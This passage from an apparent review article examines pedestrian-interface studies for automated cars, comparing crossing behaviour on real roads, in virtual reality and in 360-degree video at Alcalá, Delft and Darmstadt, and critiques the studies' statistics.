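The US Department of Transportation's *Look at Me* (2018) tested whether warnings projected into drivers' view, including ones that marked where the pedestrian was, changed how 16 drivers braked in a test vehicle in a parking lot. In a field experiment, Sugimoto, Nakamura and Hashimoto found that a system that passes information from pedestrians to the car greatly reduced the risk of a collision because the driver could stop 5 m short of the pedestrian. Both experiments concern what the driver does, and neither shows that a pedestrian would step out sooner.

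Earlier braking may not make pedestrians cross sooner. In the crossing times from Alcalá and Braunschweig, people did not step out sooner when the car braked earlier without a light. An iHMI that made a driver brake earlier would give the pedestrian a larger safety margin, but the pedestrian might still start crossing at the same moment. No road trial appears to have measured the full sequence from a message inside the car to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

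### A passenger who intervenes or reacts

A passenger in a driverless car with a stop button could press it after seeing on the screen that the car had missed or misjudged a pedestrian. The screen would have to show more than "pedestrian detected" for this to work. *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition* describes a virtual-reality study in which 15 people compared five ways of showing what the car believed a pedestrian was about to do, either on a tablet or overlaid on the view. Participants rated the information reasonable and necessary, and they preferred the overlay with three levels of clarity about the pedestrian's intention. The study was about what occupants want to know. It is harder to establish whether they would notice a mistake and act in time, especially if they are reading or asleep.

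Passengers can also communicate directly with people outside the car. Izquierdo and colleagues cite an analysis by Brown and colleagues (2023) of publicly available videos of self-driving cars in traffic, in which some passengers had to apologise for what the car did. However, the apologies came after the car had already caused confusion, and the analysis does not isolate the effect of an iHMI.

A passenger's attempt to help may even make things worse. Izquierdo and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Colley and colleagues, who used a hidden-driver car and pre-recorded videos to examine how gestures from inside an AV combine with an eHMI. Its title reports that such gestures can confuse pedestrians and make them less willing to cross. An iHMI that prompts passengers to look up at a pedestrian could lead to more of these gestures. However, the participants watched videos, and the study measured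 their willingness to cross, not whether they actually crossed.

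## The Alcalá crosswalk copied in virtual reality

Most controlled experiments on AVs and pedestrians use virtual reality, which is useful only if people cross a virtual road roughly as they would a real one. The Alcalá group checked this by building a virtual copy of its own crosswalk and repeating the road experiment in a headset. Martín Serrano and colleagues compared 18 participants in the two settings. Participants were more hesitant in the headset than on the road when the light band was off, but their behaviour in the two settings was much more similar when it was on.

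### Building the copy

The team took the road layout from OpenStreetMap and built the scene in CARLA, an open-source simulator for automated driving. They reproduced the signs, as well as the parked cars and plants that blocked the view. They used a virtual car of the same model and colour as the real one and added a light band across its whole front. The team reports using the same approach speed, braking, light timing and sequence of runs as on the road.

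Participants wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and motion sensors, which moved a virtual body that they could see as their own. They physically walked in a clear area of 8 by 3 m, where one real metre matched one virtual metre. Before the runs, they explored the street without traffic. Between runs, they stayed in the virtual scene while a researcher asked them about the last encounter.

### Did the same people do both?

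Most of the evidence suggests that the same 18 people crossed in both settings, though Martín Serrano and colleagues never state this outright. They describe a single group of participants and analyze the questionnaires with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs each person's answers from the two settings. The group consisted of 12 men and 6 women aged 24 to 62, exactly like the volunteers whose headset sessions they had reported separately in 2023.

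It is less clear whether the road or virtual reality sessions came first. In 2023 the team described the road experiments as finished and the comparison as future work, which suggests that the road came first. However, only eight of the 18 participants (44.4%) said they had interacted with an AV before. If all 18 had already done the road trial, they should all have said yes, unless they answered that question before either session.

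The order of the two tests could affect the result. People who had learned on the road that the car always stopped would probably be bolder in the headset, so testing on the road first would have hidden some of the extra caution in virtual reality. Testing in the headset first would have exaggerated that caution, because people would have been encountering the car for the first time. Having half the group start with each test would have cancelled out most of this effect.

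### Pinning down the decision

In the main road trial, Izquierdo and colleagues recorded the moment a pedestrian entered the lane. For the comparison with virtual reality, they tried to identify when the pedestrian decided to cross. If the pedestrian had stopped, the team used the first video frame in which they moved again. If the pedestrian had only slowed down, it used the frame in which they sped up. If the pedestrian never changed pace, it used the moment they saw the car. If the pedestrian never looked at the car, it used the frame in which they first appeared on the car's front camera.

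The team measured the space gap from the car to the centre of the crosswalk at that moment. Crossing initiation time ran from the first sight of the car to the decision, and the team set it to zero for anyone who decided before noticing the car. Gazing time was crossing initiation time plus any time spent looking at the car while crossing. The team also counted strides in a four-second window around the decision and estimated walking pace from ankle movement.

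A small space gap here is a sign of caution rather than recklessness. The car was stopping in any case, so pedestrians who waited longer decided to cross when it was nearer.

The car followed the same programmed braking in both settings, so comparing one condition across the two avoids a problem in the road trial, where distances after gentle and hard braking were not directly comparable. The comparison is weaker if the cue to turn round was timed differently. A cue half a second later in the headset sessions would have put the car 2 or 3 m nearer when participants decided, even if nobody hesitated longer.

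### Hesitant without the light

The team published the space gaps and waiting times as box plots, without averages. For each comparison between the settings, it gave a percentage that it called the certainty of the discrepancy. The last column combines the other four into a single score for greater caution in virtual reality.

| Braking | Light | Space gap larger on the road | Waited longer in virtual reality | Felt safer on the road | Braking felt harder in virtual reality | Combined caution score |
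|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 99.8% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 99.9% |
| Hard | Off | 99.3% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Gentle | On | 88.0% | 67.5% | 55.6% | 58.3% | 72.5% |
| Hard | On | 77.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

A figure above 95% is significant at the team's 5% threshold. With the light off, people decided when the car was significantly nearer in virtual reality than at the real crosswalk, however it braked. They also waited longer in virtual reality, but that difference was significant only with gentle braking. With the light on, neither distance nor waiting time differed significantly.

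That does not make the two settings equivalent, because with only 18 people the tests could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The space gap tended to be larger on the road in all four conditions. The team also did not directly test whether the light narrowed the difference between the settings.

The light lengthened the space gap both at the real crosswalk and in virtual reality when the car braked gently. When the car braked hard, it did so only in virtual reality. The 2023 paper reports the same effect in the headset using the moment people entered the lane, so the finding does not depend on the rules for identifying a decision. A researcher with only the headset data would have concluded that the light works whether the car brakes gently or hard.

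The stride counts complicate this contrast. The team gave these averages for the four-second window:

| Braking | Light | Strides on the road | Strides in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 2.54 | 2.22 |
| Hard | Off | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Gentle | On | 3.29 | 2.53 |
| Hard | On | 2.94 | 2.72 |

On the road, the light added 0.66 strides when the car braked hard. The standard deviations were 0.73 and 0.62, so with 18 people this is unlikely to be chance. The light seems to have changed how people walked in these runs, although it did not detectably change the car's distance when they made their decision. This fits the main road trial, where the TTC result was also weak evidence of an effect under hard braking. By this measure, the light had a larger effect on the road than in the headset, where it added 0.44 strides with hard braking and 0.31 with gentle braking.

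The team also concluded that people walked slightly slower in virtual reality in every condition, but the evidence for this is uneven. The team's method could only distinguish paces at least about 0.24 cycles per second apart. On the road, the strongest frequency in the ankle movement was 0.73 cycles per second with the light off and 0.98 with it on. In virtual reality, it was 0.73 in all four conditions. With the light off, the strongest frequency was therefore the same in both settings, and only the weaker ones suggest a slower walk.

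People watched the car for longer in virtual reality in all four conditions, with certainties of 99.4% to 99.9%. Most of the extra time came after the decision, while they were crossing. Martín Serrano and colleagues think participants found the virtual car interesting and entertaining. The equipment may also have contributed. The Quest 2 has no eye tracker, so gaze was probably measured as head direction. A headset also has a narrower field of view than the naked eye, so people have to turn towards a virtual car when they could see a real one out of the corner of their eye.

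### What a certainty of 99.8% means

The first figure in the table, 99.8%, is one minus the p-value of a t-test. If the average gap were the same on the road and in virtual reality, a sample of this size would show a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 0.2% of the time. The 99.8% is therefore not the probability that people leave a larger gap on the road.

The calculation assumes that there is no behavioural gap, so it cannot give the probability that there is one. That probability also depends on how plausible a gap was beforehand and how often the test detects a real one. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 comparisons and there is a true difference in only ten. If its test detects eight of these and, at the 5% threshold, wrongly flags four or five of the other 90, more than a third of its "95% certain" findings are false. A behavioural gap was more plausible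 beforehand than the one in ten in this example, so the Alcalá figure is less misleading than it could be. It still does not give the size of the difference, since a small consistent difference can produce the same percentage as a large variable one.

The combined score has a further problem. The team used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values from several tests:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

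For hard braking without the light, the four p-values are 0.007, 0.116, 0.078 and 0.121, which gives X = 23.6. If there were no difference between the settings and the four tests were independent, X would be at least this large 0.3% of the time. Subtracting that from 100% gives the published 99.7%, and the same calculation reproduces the other three scores.

The tests are not independent, though, because they concern the same people in the same crossings. Space gap and crossing initiation time are almost the same measurement. The car's position depends only on the time since it began its approach, so the longer someone waits after seeing it, the nearer it is when they decide. A person who felt unsafe probably also judged the braking to be harsher. Fisher's method treats each test as independent evidence. In the extreme case, entering a single result with p = 0.05 four times gives a combined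 p-value of 0.002, which raises the "certainty" from 95% to 99.8% without any new data.

A cruder method, which multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, is valid however closely the measures are related. In the order of the table, it gives 0.008, 0.028, 0.48 and 0.90. The team tested for differences in both directions, and allowing for that doubles the first two values to 0.016 and 0.056. The evidence for extra caution without the light therefore remains statistically significant with gentle braking and is borderline with hard braking.

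With hard braking and the light on, there is no good evidence that people were more cautious in virtual reality than on the road, or the reverse. The team calculated a score of 26.4% for the claim that people were more cautious in virtual reality and 52.7% for the claim that they were more cautious on the road. These scores are not the probabilities that the claims are true, because the probabilities of opposite claims would add up to 100%.

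### Why people waited for the virtual car

Participants at Alcalá were more careful in the headset than at the real crosswalk, mainly when the car had no light on. This runs against the usual worry that people take more risks in virtual reality.

The team first suggests that the virtual light was more conspicuous than the real one, which had to compete with bright sunlight. After the gentle stop, participants credited the virtual light more than the real one for their confidence (95.0%). Izquierdo and colleagues had checked the real band in summer sun and found it visible at the distances they needed, but it could still have been less striking than the virtual one. Extra brightness might explain why the light worked in the headset even when the car braked hard, but it is a poor explanation for the runs in which the light was off. It could have affected those runs only indirectly, if people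 who had seen a vivid green signal in one run waited for it in the next. The Braunschweig participants seemed to do something like this when the band stayed steady.

Adjusting the virtual light to match the real one, as the team proposes, would test this explanation. Adding a second group that never saw any light would also test it, by showing whether the unlit car still made people wait longer in the headset.

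The scene also ran at only 15 to 20 frames per second. Martín Serrano and colleagues mention that this might weaken the feeling of being there, but it could also have made the braking harder to see. At 15 frames per second, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves 56 cm between images. After a second of gentle braking it moves about 50 cm, and people had to notice that difference in a car more than 30 m away. But a change from red to green is nearly as clear at 15 frames per second as at 60. Slow rendering would therefore make people wait longer when they had only the car's movement to go on, and would matter much less when the light was on, which roughly matches the results.

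The team could easily test this explanation by running the same scene with and without the car's simulated sensors and leaving everything else unchanged. The frame rate was low because CARLA was also simulating those sensors, which takes a lot of computing power, and the pedestrian does not need them.

Inexperience with virtual reality is another possible explanation, since half of the participants had never used a headset and another third had tried one only once. In *Over time and under pressure*, 30 people crossed repeatedly in virtual reality and came to start crossing 31% earlier. However, they were getting used to AVs as well as to the headset, so the figure does not separate the two effects. Martín Serrano and colleagues recommend practice crossings with traffic that do not count towards the results. If people practised with ordinary virtual cars until their crossing times levelled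 off, and still waited longer for an unlit AV than on the road, inexperience could not be the whole explanation.

Participants rated the virtual car the least realistic part of the scene, at 3.94 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for the street and 4.04 for their own virtual body. Some did not hear its engine, and some did not find any of the braking threatening. A pedestrian who cannot hear a car slowing down loses a cue that could be used in place of the light, as the Braunschweig participants did when they wore ear muffs. The Alcalá team suggests making the car's engine sound and movement more realistic.

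People may also walk more slowly in a headset because they know there are walls they cannot see. Having participants cross both the real and the virtual road with no car in sight would measure this slowing directly.

These explanations have different consequences for other headset studies. If the main problem is a lamp that is too bright, researchers can dim it. If people have trouble seeing an unlit virtual car slow down, the comparison condition is flawed. Researchers measure the benefit of an eHMI against the same car without one, so anything that makes people wait too long for the unlit car will make the light look more useful than it would be on a road.

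### Other comparisons of real and virtual crossings

Other researchers have also found differences between real and virtual crossings, but not always in the same direction. Schneider and colleagues gave three groups of 30 young adults the same task on a test track near Munich, in a CAVE and in a headset. Participants stepped forward when they thought the gap between two cars was large enough. The cars kept a constant speed and never yielded. People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the CAVE and 36.0% in the headset, and in both simulators they set off roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds later than on the track.

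Setting off later is not necessarily safer when the car is not going to stop. In the CAVE, people accepted nearly as many gaps as on the track but started crossing later. If they had walked at their normal speed, a car would have hit them in 11.5% of the crossings they started, compared with 3.8% on the track and 2.8% in the headset. The equipment caused part of this delay, because the CAVE had no floor projection and a car vanished while it was directly in front of the participant.

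Their participants also misjudged how the setting had affected them. People on the track thought they would take more risks in real life, while people in the simulators thought they would be more careful. But the measurements showed that people in the simulators had already been more hesitant than those on the track, which suggests they would be less careful in real life.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a comparison by Angulo and colleagues (2023), who filmed 153 pedestrians at a marked crosswalk without signals on an ordinary street in Virginia and had 49 participants cross in virtual reality. The critical gap was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality, but walking speed did not differ significantly. Unlike the volunteers in virtual reality, the people on the street were on their way somewhere. In *Over time and under pressure*, participants under time pressure decided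 about 47% faster than those without it, so the critical gap may have been longer in virtual reality partly because the volunteers were in no hurry.

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) found the opposite in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*. They had the same 30 people do one task on a real road and in a headset, and found that the order made no difference. Participants watched a car approach and stepped back once they thought it was no longer safe to cross. On average, they stepped back when the car was about 2 seconds away in the headset and 2.8 seconds away on the real road, so by that measure they took more risks in virtual reality.

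| Study | People | Response | Difference in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín Serrano and colleagues | 18, apparently the same in both settings | Crossed in front of a yielding car | Decided with the car nearer when the light was off |
| Schneider and colleagues | 30 in each of three groups | Stepped forward to use a gap | Set off later, and accepted fewer gaps in the headset |
| Angulo and colleagues | 153 on the street, 49 in virtual reality | Crossed through traffic | Waited longer and chose larger gaps |
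| Feldstein and Dyszak | The same 30 in both settings | Stepped back when crossing became unsafe | Stepped back later |

To reconcile these results, Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may be slower to commit to any decision, whether to go or to give up. The same hesitation makes them look cautious when they are deciding to step forward but reckless when they are deciding to step back. The Alcalá results fit this explanation, since the participants there had to decide to go.

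The two studies in which approaching cars did not yield also suggest why people might hesitate. Feldstein and Dyszak found that on the real road people judged by how many seconds away the car was, but in the headset they seemed to judge by its distance and ignore its speed. Schneider's participants were also more willing to accept the same time gap when the cars were faster and therefore further away. That effect was significant in both simulators but not on the track, where it was in the same direction and about two thirds as strong.

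A pedestrian who pays little attention to speed will be slow to notice that a car is braking. At Alcalá, that would matter most when the light was off, because braking was then the only sign that the car would yield. Feldstein and Dyszak, and the Munich group, used different equipment from the Alcalá team, so the difficulty may come with virtual reality in general. If so, a higher frame rate alone might not be enough to make people treat the unlit virtual car like the real one.

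## Delft: the same people on a road, in 360-degree video and in virtual reality

A viewer of a 360-degree video wears a headset but sees footage of a real street and a real car, so the setting falls between a real road and an animated one. In early 2019 two master's students at Delft University of Technology, Marc Barendse and Rakshit Agarwal, tested the same people in all three settings. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, Barendse (2019) examined how two text displays affected crossing decisions. Agarwal's thesis examined how well the simulations matched the road.

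### A button instead of a step

Thirty students with a mean age of 25 stood on the pavement of the Heertjeslaan, a two-lane public road that the team had closed to other traffic. A Toyota Prius approached at 30 km/h. To make it look like an AV, its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where participants couldn't see his hands, and avoided eye contact. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, and could release it and press it again as often as they liked. The team told them never to actually cross. A week or more later, 28 of them repeated the task in a headset, once with filmed cars and once with animated ones.

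The car had an LED text display on its front, which the team tested in three versions. One was blank, one gave the pedestrian advice (a red WAIT that changed to a green WALK), and one gave the car's status (a red DRIVE that changed to a green BRAKE). In each setting, participants saw each version twice, once when the car drove past and once when it yielded. In the yielding trials, the text turned green when the car was 50 m away. The car then stopped for six seconds, and the text went back to red two seconds before the car moved off.

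Barendse analysed the button from the moment the car was 75 m away until it reached the participant. These are the averages for the three settings combined:

| Measure | Car | Blank | WAIT/WALK | DRIVE/BRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance over which people felt safe | Yielded | 50% | 64% | 63% |
| | Drove on | 48% | 40% | 46% |
| Share of the time for which people felt safe | Yielded | 58% | 57% | 53% |
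| | Drove on | 49% | 40% | 46% |
| Car's distance when people first released the button | Yielded | 44.6 m | 37.3 m | 38.8 m |
| | Drove on | 42.2 m | 47.8 m | 43.1 m |
| Number of presses and releases | Yielded | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| | Drove on | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When the car yielded, both displays significantly increased the share of the distance over which people felt safe, and people changed their minds less often. When it drove on, only WAIT made people significantly more cautious.

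Barendse's abstract states that people felt safe for significantly more of the total time when the car stopped and displayed a message. The detailed results support this for distance but not for time. The average share of time that people felt safe was slightly lower with a message, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). The six seconds the car stood still counted toward the total time but added no distance. The display turned red for the last two of those seconds, so anyone who obeyed it would have released the button earlier than someone facing a blank screen. Releasing it then is a sensible response to a car about to move, but it lowers the measured share of time that people felt safe.

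In the yielding trials, the published TTC seems to be the time until the car actually reached the participant, so it is not comparable with the TTC in other trials. In the animated version, people facing a blank display first released the button when the car was 39.3 m away on average. At 30 km/h, the car would cover that distance in 4.7 seconds, but the published TTC is 12.7 seconds. The extra eight seconds are roughly what braking, standing and pulling away would add. When the car drove on, dividing distance by speed gives the same number as the actual arrival time.

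### The three settings compared

The appendix to the thesis gives the results separately for each setting. These are the trials in which the car yielded:

| Measure | Setting | Blank | WAIT/WALK | DRIVE/BRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance | Road | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| | Video | 53% | 68% | 68% |
| | Animation | 49% | 58% | 57% |
| Share of the time | Road | 40% | 52% | 45% |
| | Video | 81% | 63% | 60% |
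| | Animation | 52% | 56% | 53% |
| Distance at first release | Road | 47.3 m | 39.5 m | 40.3 m |
| | Video | 47.2 m | 35.6 m | 38.7 m |
| | Animation | 39.3 m | 36.6 m | 37.3 m |
| Presses and releases | Road | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | Video | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| | Animation | 2.8 | 2.6 | about 2.8 |

(The last figure is inferred from the pooled average, because the thesis prints a garbled number there.)

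The displays increased the share of the distance by about 14 percentage points on the road and in the video, but by only 7 to 9 in the animation. Their effect on the first release was largest in the video and smallest in the animation, at less than 3 m. Changes of mind followed the same order. Within a single setting, versions of the display differed significantly on measures of behaviour only in the video.

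The displays may still have worked on the road, because with 28 to 30 people and one trial per combination, the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. For most measures, Barendse also found no significant evidence that the display's effect depended on the setting. But a reader who sees only the pooled results would overestimate how strongly the road data support them.

The blank trials show roughly how much the measurements varied by chance. With a blank display, a yielding car looks the same as a non-yielding one until it brakes, and most people first released the button before it braked. The two blank trials should therefore have given similar release distances, but they differed by 5.0 m in the video and 3.8 m in the animation. The display's effect on release distance in the animation was smaller than that 3.8 m difference.

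The video result for the share of time people felt safe is stranger. With a blank display it was 81%, twice as much as on the road, and the other displays appeared to lower it. Barendse notes that the measure is sensitive to differences in speed between trials. Each trial was filmed beforehand, so all participants saw the same approach in each condition. If the car with the blank display braked slightly earlier or stood slightly longer than in the other clips, all 28 people would have responded to that difference, and it would look like an effect of the display. On the road, such differences varied from person to person and partly averaged out. Several recordings of each condition would have solved the problem.

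### Slower to give up in the headset

When the car drove on, people were clearly more cautious on the road than in either simulation.

| Measure | Setting | Blank | WAIT | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | Road | 45% | 35% | 46% |
| | Video | 48% | 40% | 44% |
| | Animation | 53% | 45% | 49% |
| Distance at first release | Road | 49.3 m | 55.9 m | 46.1 m |
| | Video | 42.2 m | 45.7 m | 44.8 m |
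| | Animation | 35.5 m | 41.3 m | 38.4 m |
| TTC at first release | Road | 6.8 s | 7.6 s | 6.2 s |
| | Video | 5.4 s | 5.9 s | 5.8 s |
| | Animation | 4.3 s | 5.0 s | 4.6 s |

The setting had a significant effect on both distance and TTC. With a blank display, people on the road stopped feeling safe 2.5 seconds earlier than in the animation. Assuming a road 6 m wide and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, crossing takes 4.3 seconds. The average person on the road therefore stopped feeling safe while there was still more than enough time to cross, unlike the average person in the animation.

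People were more cautious on the road than in the animation, even though the car on the road was slower. Dividing the release distances by the TTCs gives an average speed of 26 or 27 km/h on the road and 30 km/h in the animation.

This may be consistent with the greater caution in the headset at Alcalá. The Delft participants, like Feldstein and Dyszak's, had to decide when to give up an opportunity to cross, and Schneider's idea that people commit slowly in virtual reality would explain both results. An augmented-reality test from Schneider's research project adds a little evidence that people also hesitate to step out. According to *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, a record kept by the German research funder DFG, 13 people on a test track who watched virtual cars superimposed on a video image of the track accepted fewer gaps than people facing real cars there.

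Another possible explanation is the order of the sessions. The crossing task on the road always came first, so by the time participants put on the headset, they had seen the car approach six times and learned that the display was always right. This could have made them bolder. But order can't explain everything, because the team varied whether the video or the animation came next, and people still gave up later in the animation than in the video.

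For two other tasks, in which people judged distances and speeds, the team did vary whether the road came first.

### Judging distance and speed

Participants called out how far away a parked car was and, in separate trials, how fast a car was going when it was 50 m away. Barendse reproduces the averages from Agarwal's thesis:

| Actual value | Road | Video | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.5 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
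| 16 m | 15.8 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| 25 m | 24.1 | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| 40 m | 40.3 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| 63 m | 62.4 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| 100 m | 103.8 | 105.7 | 110.4 |
| 20 km/h | 15.3 | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| 30 km/h | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.8 |
| 40 km/h | 33.6 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| 50 km/h | 45.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 |

On the road, average distance estimates were almost exactly right, but people underestimated the car's speed by 4 to 6 km/h. Speed estimates were most accurate in the video. The only significant difference between settings was between the video and the animation at 30 km/h.

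Individual estimates varied widely. At 100 m, the standard deviation was 53 m on the road and 79 m in the animation, so the tests could have missed sizeable differences. Traffic cones stood at the six distances, which gave participants landmarks that a pedestrian on an ordinary street would lack, although they did not know how far away the cones were.

People may have given up later in the animation partly because they overestimated the car's time to arrival most there. A car 40 m away at 30 km/h would arrive in 4.8 seconds, but dividing the average estimated distance by the average estimated speed gives 5.5 seconds on the road, 5.7 in the video and 6.7 in the animation. If people gave up at the same perceived time to arrival in every setting, this would explain about half of the 2.5-second difference between the road and the animation, but very little of the difference between the road and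 the video. The calculation is only a rough guide because it uses averages, most of which did not differ significantly.

Barendse concludes from Agarwal's work that both simulations were realistic enough for studies of this kind, partly because people's sense of being at a real road did not differ significantly between settings. This is weak support, because the rating scale may not be able to detect important differences between a real road and a simulated one. People standing beside the actual road rated their sense of being there at 5.2 out of 7, and people watching the video rated it at 5.1.

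### Uneven braking and an unconvincing disguise

The human driver began to brake between 20 and 30 m from the participant, at 1.5 to 3.5 m/s², and stopped between 2.5 and 6.5 m away. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 23 m to stop at 1.5 m/s² and 10 m at 3.5 m/s². The animated car always began to brake 20 m away, at 2.5 m/s², and stopped 6 m away.

The midpoints for the road are inconsistent, because braking from 25 m to a stop at 4.5 m takes about 1.7 m/s², not 2.5 m/s². The real car probably braked earlier and more gently on average than its animated copy, giving people on the road a little more warning from its movement. This matters more for the changes of mind and the share of time and distance than for the first release, which mostly came before the braking.

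The uneven braking also affects comparisons within the road trials, where each participant saw each display on a yielding car only once. Comparing one person's responses to WALK and BRAKE therefore also meant comparing two different stops.

After the trials, the team asked people how they thought the car was being driven, and Barendse converted the answers to a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 4 (fully automated).

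| Setting | Blank | WAIT/WALK | DRIVE/BRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Video | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Animation | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

On the road with a blank display, people leaned towards thinking that a human was driving. One participant commented that they had expected contact with the driver. In the pooled results, the text made people significantly more likely to think the car was automated. Scores were highest in the video, perhaps because the driver was harder to see there.

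Because the car seemed more automated with text than without it, the trial can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of how automated people thought the car was.

When the display was blank, the panel was still on the front of the car, and some participants found it suspicious. One said it was unclear whether it was going to show something, and another hesitated because it was not switched on. Participants rated the blank panel −0.7 for usefulness on a scale from −2 to 2, and each of the two texts 1.0. Part of the texts' advantage may be that the blank panel looked broken. An ordinary Prius with no panel would have been a better baseline for judging whether cars need displays.

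### Advice or vehicle status?

Barendse expected WAIT/WALK to have a stronger effect than DRIVE/BRAKE, because people more easily understand a message written from their own point of view. The results mostly did not support this. The two texts received almost identical ratings for usefulness and satisfaction, and they had similar effects on behaviour when the car yielded. The only significant difference was that WAIT held people back more than DRIVE when the car drove on.

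The words may have mattered little because people often could not read them. Letters need to be about 25 cm high to be legible from 50 m, by the standard Clamann cites for crossing signals, and the display had only 12 rows of LEDs. The text was even harder to read in the headsets. The front of the display was 0.8 m wide, which at 50 m spans about nine pixels in the headset used for the animation. Even with five pixels per letter, WALK would become legible only about 20 m away, where the animated car started to brake. Until then, participants could see little more than red turning to green, and both texts used the same colours. Some said they had relied mainly on the colour change. Two of the original 30 participants were colour-blind, and the words may have mattered more for them.

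The results when the car drove on fit this explanation. The red text did not change in those trials, so people had the whole approach to read it. On the road, where the text was easiest to read, people felt safe 35% of the time with WAIT and 46% with DRIVE. The difference was only 3 or 4 points in the two simulations. The 11-point difference was not significant on the road alone, but the results suggest that headset tests can miss a difference between two wordings that would appear on a real street.

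BRAKE was also at a disadvantage because it appeared before the car braked. The display turned green when the car was 50 m away, but the real car typically started to brake at about 25 m, so for three seconds it showed BRAKE while still travelling at 30 km/h. A participant who compared the word with the car's movement would have found that it was false. WALK did not have this problem because it did not describe what the car was doing. "STOPPING FOR YOU", or a status message that appeared when braking began, would have been a fairer comparison with WALK.

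Another field test supported advice more clearly. Twenty-four people met an automated car at a crosswalk, and its outside screen showed either a command or a status message, as text or as a graphic. The researchers concluded that commands did more than status messages to help people cross efficiently, and that text was easier to understand than graphics. But they designed the test to find which display pedestrians preferred, and at Delft and Duke, people's opinions of a display were a poor guide to how much it changed their decisions. At Duke, neither the advice display nor the speed display changed decision times.

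Participants at Delft disagreed about being told what to do. Some found WAIT/WALK clear and easy to follow. Others said it felt unnatural, that they would rather decide for themselves, or that they could not tell whether the message was meant for them. One asked what would happen if there were more vehicles, which is Clamann's objection to "safe to cross". Those who preferred DRIVE/BRAKE liked having a second check on their judgement of the car. Some others found DRIVE/BRAKE confusing, and one thought BRAKE was useful but DRIVE was not.

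Barendse suggests that other considerations could decide between the two kinds of message, since their effects were so similar. A status message is simpler to build, because the car only has to report on itself. Advice raises the question of who is responsible if it is wrong. A trial on a closed road with one car and one pedestrian cannot test this, because there is no other traffic to make WALK dangerous. Such trials therefore tend to make advice look better than it is, and a fair comparison would need a second vehicle that does not stop.

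## Repeated exposure and misleading signals: Darmstadt and the simulator studies

Most participants in the trials so far encountered the car on a single day. If AVs with signal lights become common, pedestrians will see the same signal daily and may come to rely on it. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany looked for early signs of such reliance by testing people in three sessions within five days.

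### Three sessions in Darmstadt

The team published the trial in 2022 as *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-one people aged 21 to 26 took part, but the analysis covers only 17, because three discovered the driver, who was hidden in a seat costume, and one did not finish. The car approached at 20 km/h. In half of the runs it drove past without slowing, and in the other half it began to brake 22 m (four seconds) from the participant and stopped about a metre short. As in Delft, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

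A band of LEDs ran round the roof. Seven of the 17 participants saw only a small steady section, which showed that the car was automated. For the other ten, the section nearest to them also lit up when the car was 22 m away, to show that it had detected them, and pulsed if the car was going to yield. Each session began with training on the lights. Participants then met an ordinary car with a visible driver four times and the disguised car 20 times.

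This is the share of the approach, from 40 m to 2 m, over which people felt safe when the car yielded:

| Car | Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | Status light only | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Disguised | Status, detection and yielding | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| Ordinary | Status light only | 64% | 82% | 85% |
| Ordinary | Status, detection and yielding | 74% | 78% | 84% |

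The main finding was that, by the third session, people who saw the full signal felt safe at every distance below 10 m in all of the roughly 95 runs. People who saw only the status light still hesitated, most of all when the car was about 5 m away. Dey found that a light helped most when the car was rolling slowly, and the Darmstadt car may have rolled slowly for much of its stop. Braking evenly from 20 km/h to a stop over 21 m takes 7.6 seconds, at 0.73 m/s². The published mean deceleration is only 0.55 m/s². If that is an average over time, the stop took about ten seconds, so the car must have braked harder at first and then crept forward.

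However, this finding is based on the shape of a graph. The overall scores did not differ significantly between the two lights (p = 0.96), and the disguised car's score did not rise significantly over the sessions (p = 0.087). The full signal's advantage near the car did not raise that group's total either. Since the group felt safe over the whole of the last 8 m, it must have felt safe over roughly 80% of the stretch from 40 m to 10 m, compared with at least 83% for the status group. With groups of seven and ten, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more.

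Only the score for the ordinary car, which had no light, changed significantly over time, rising from 70% to 84% across all 17 participants. Participants always met this car first, so in the first session they were still getting used to the task. Much of what they learned was probably how the approaching car braked, which was the same every time.

When the car drove past, neither experience nor the lights made a difference. Half of the participants felt safe until the car was about 20 m away, and nobody felt safe below 10 m. In these runs the full-signal group still saw the detection light, without the pulse, but it did not make them more willing to cross. They had learned in training what each light meant, and the detection light was accurate.

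### How quickly people learn a new light

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) used a CAVE simulator at the University of Leeds to study 40 people who received no training. Each person faced 144 pairs of cars and could cross between the first car and the second. In half of the pairs, the second car began to brake 38.5 m away and stopped 2.5 m short. In half of those cases, it also gave a signal as it began to brake. For 20 people, the signal was the slowly pulsing cyan band from the interACT project. For the other 20, the car flashed its headlights, which British drivers often do to let someone go first, although the Highway Code says that drivers should flash their headlights only to make others aware of the car.

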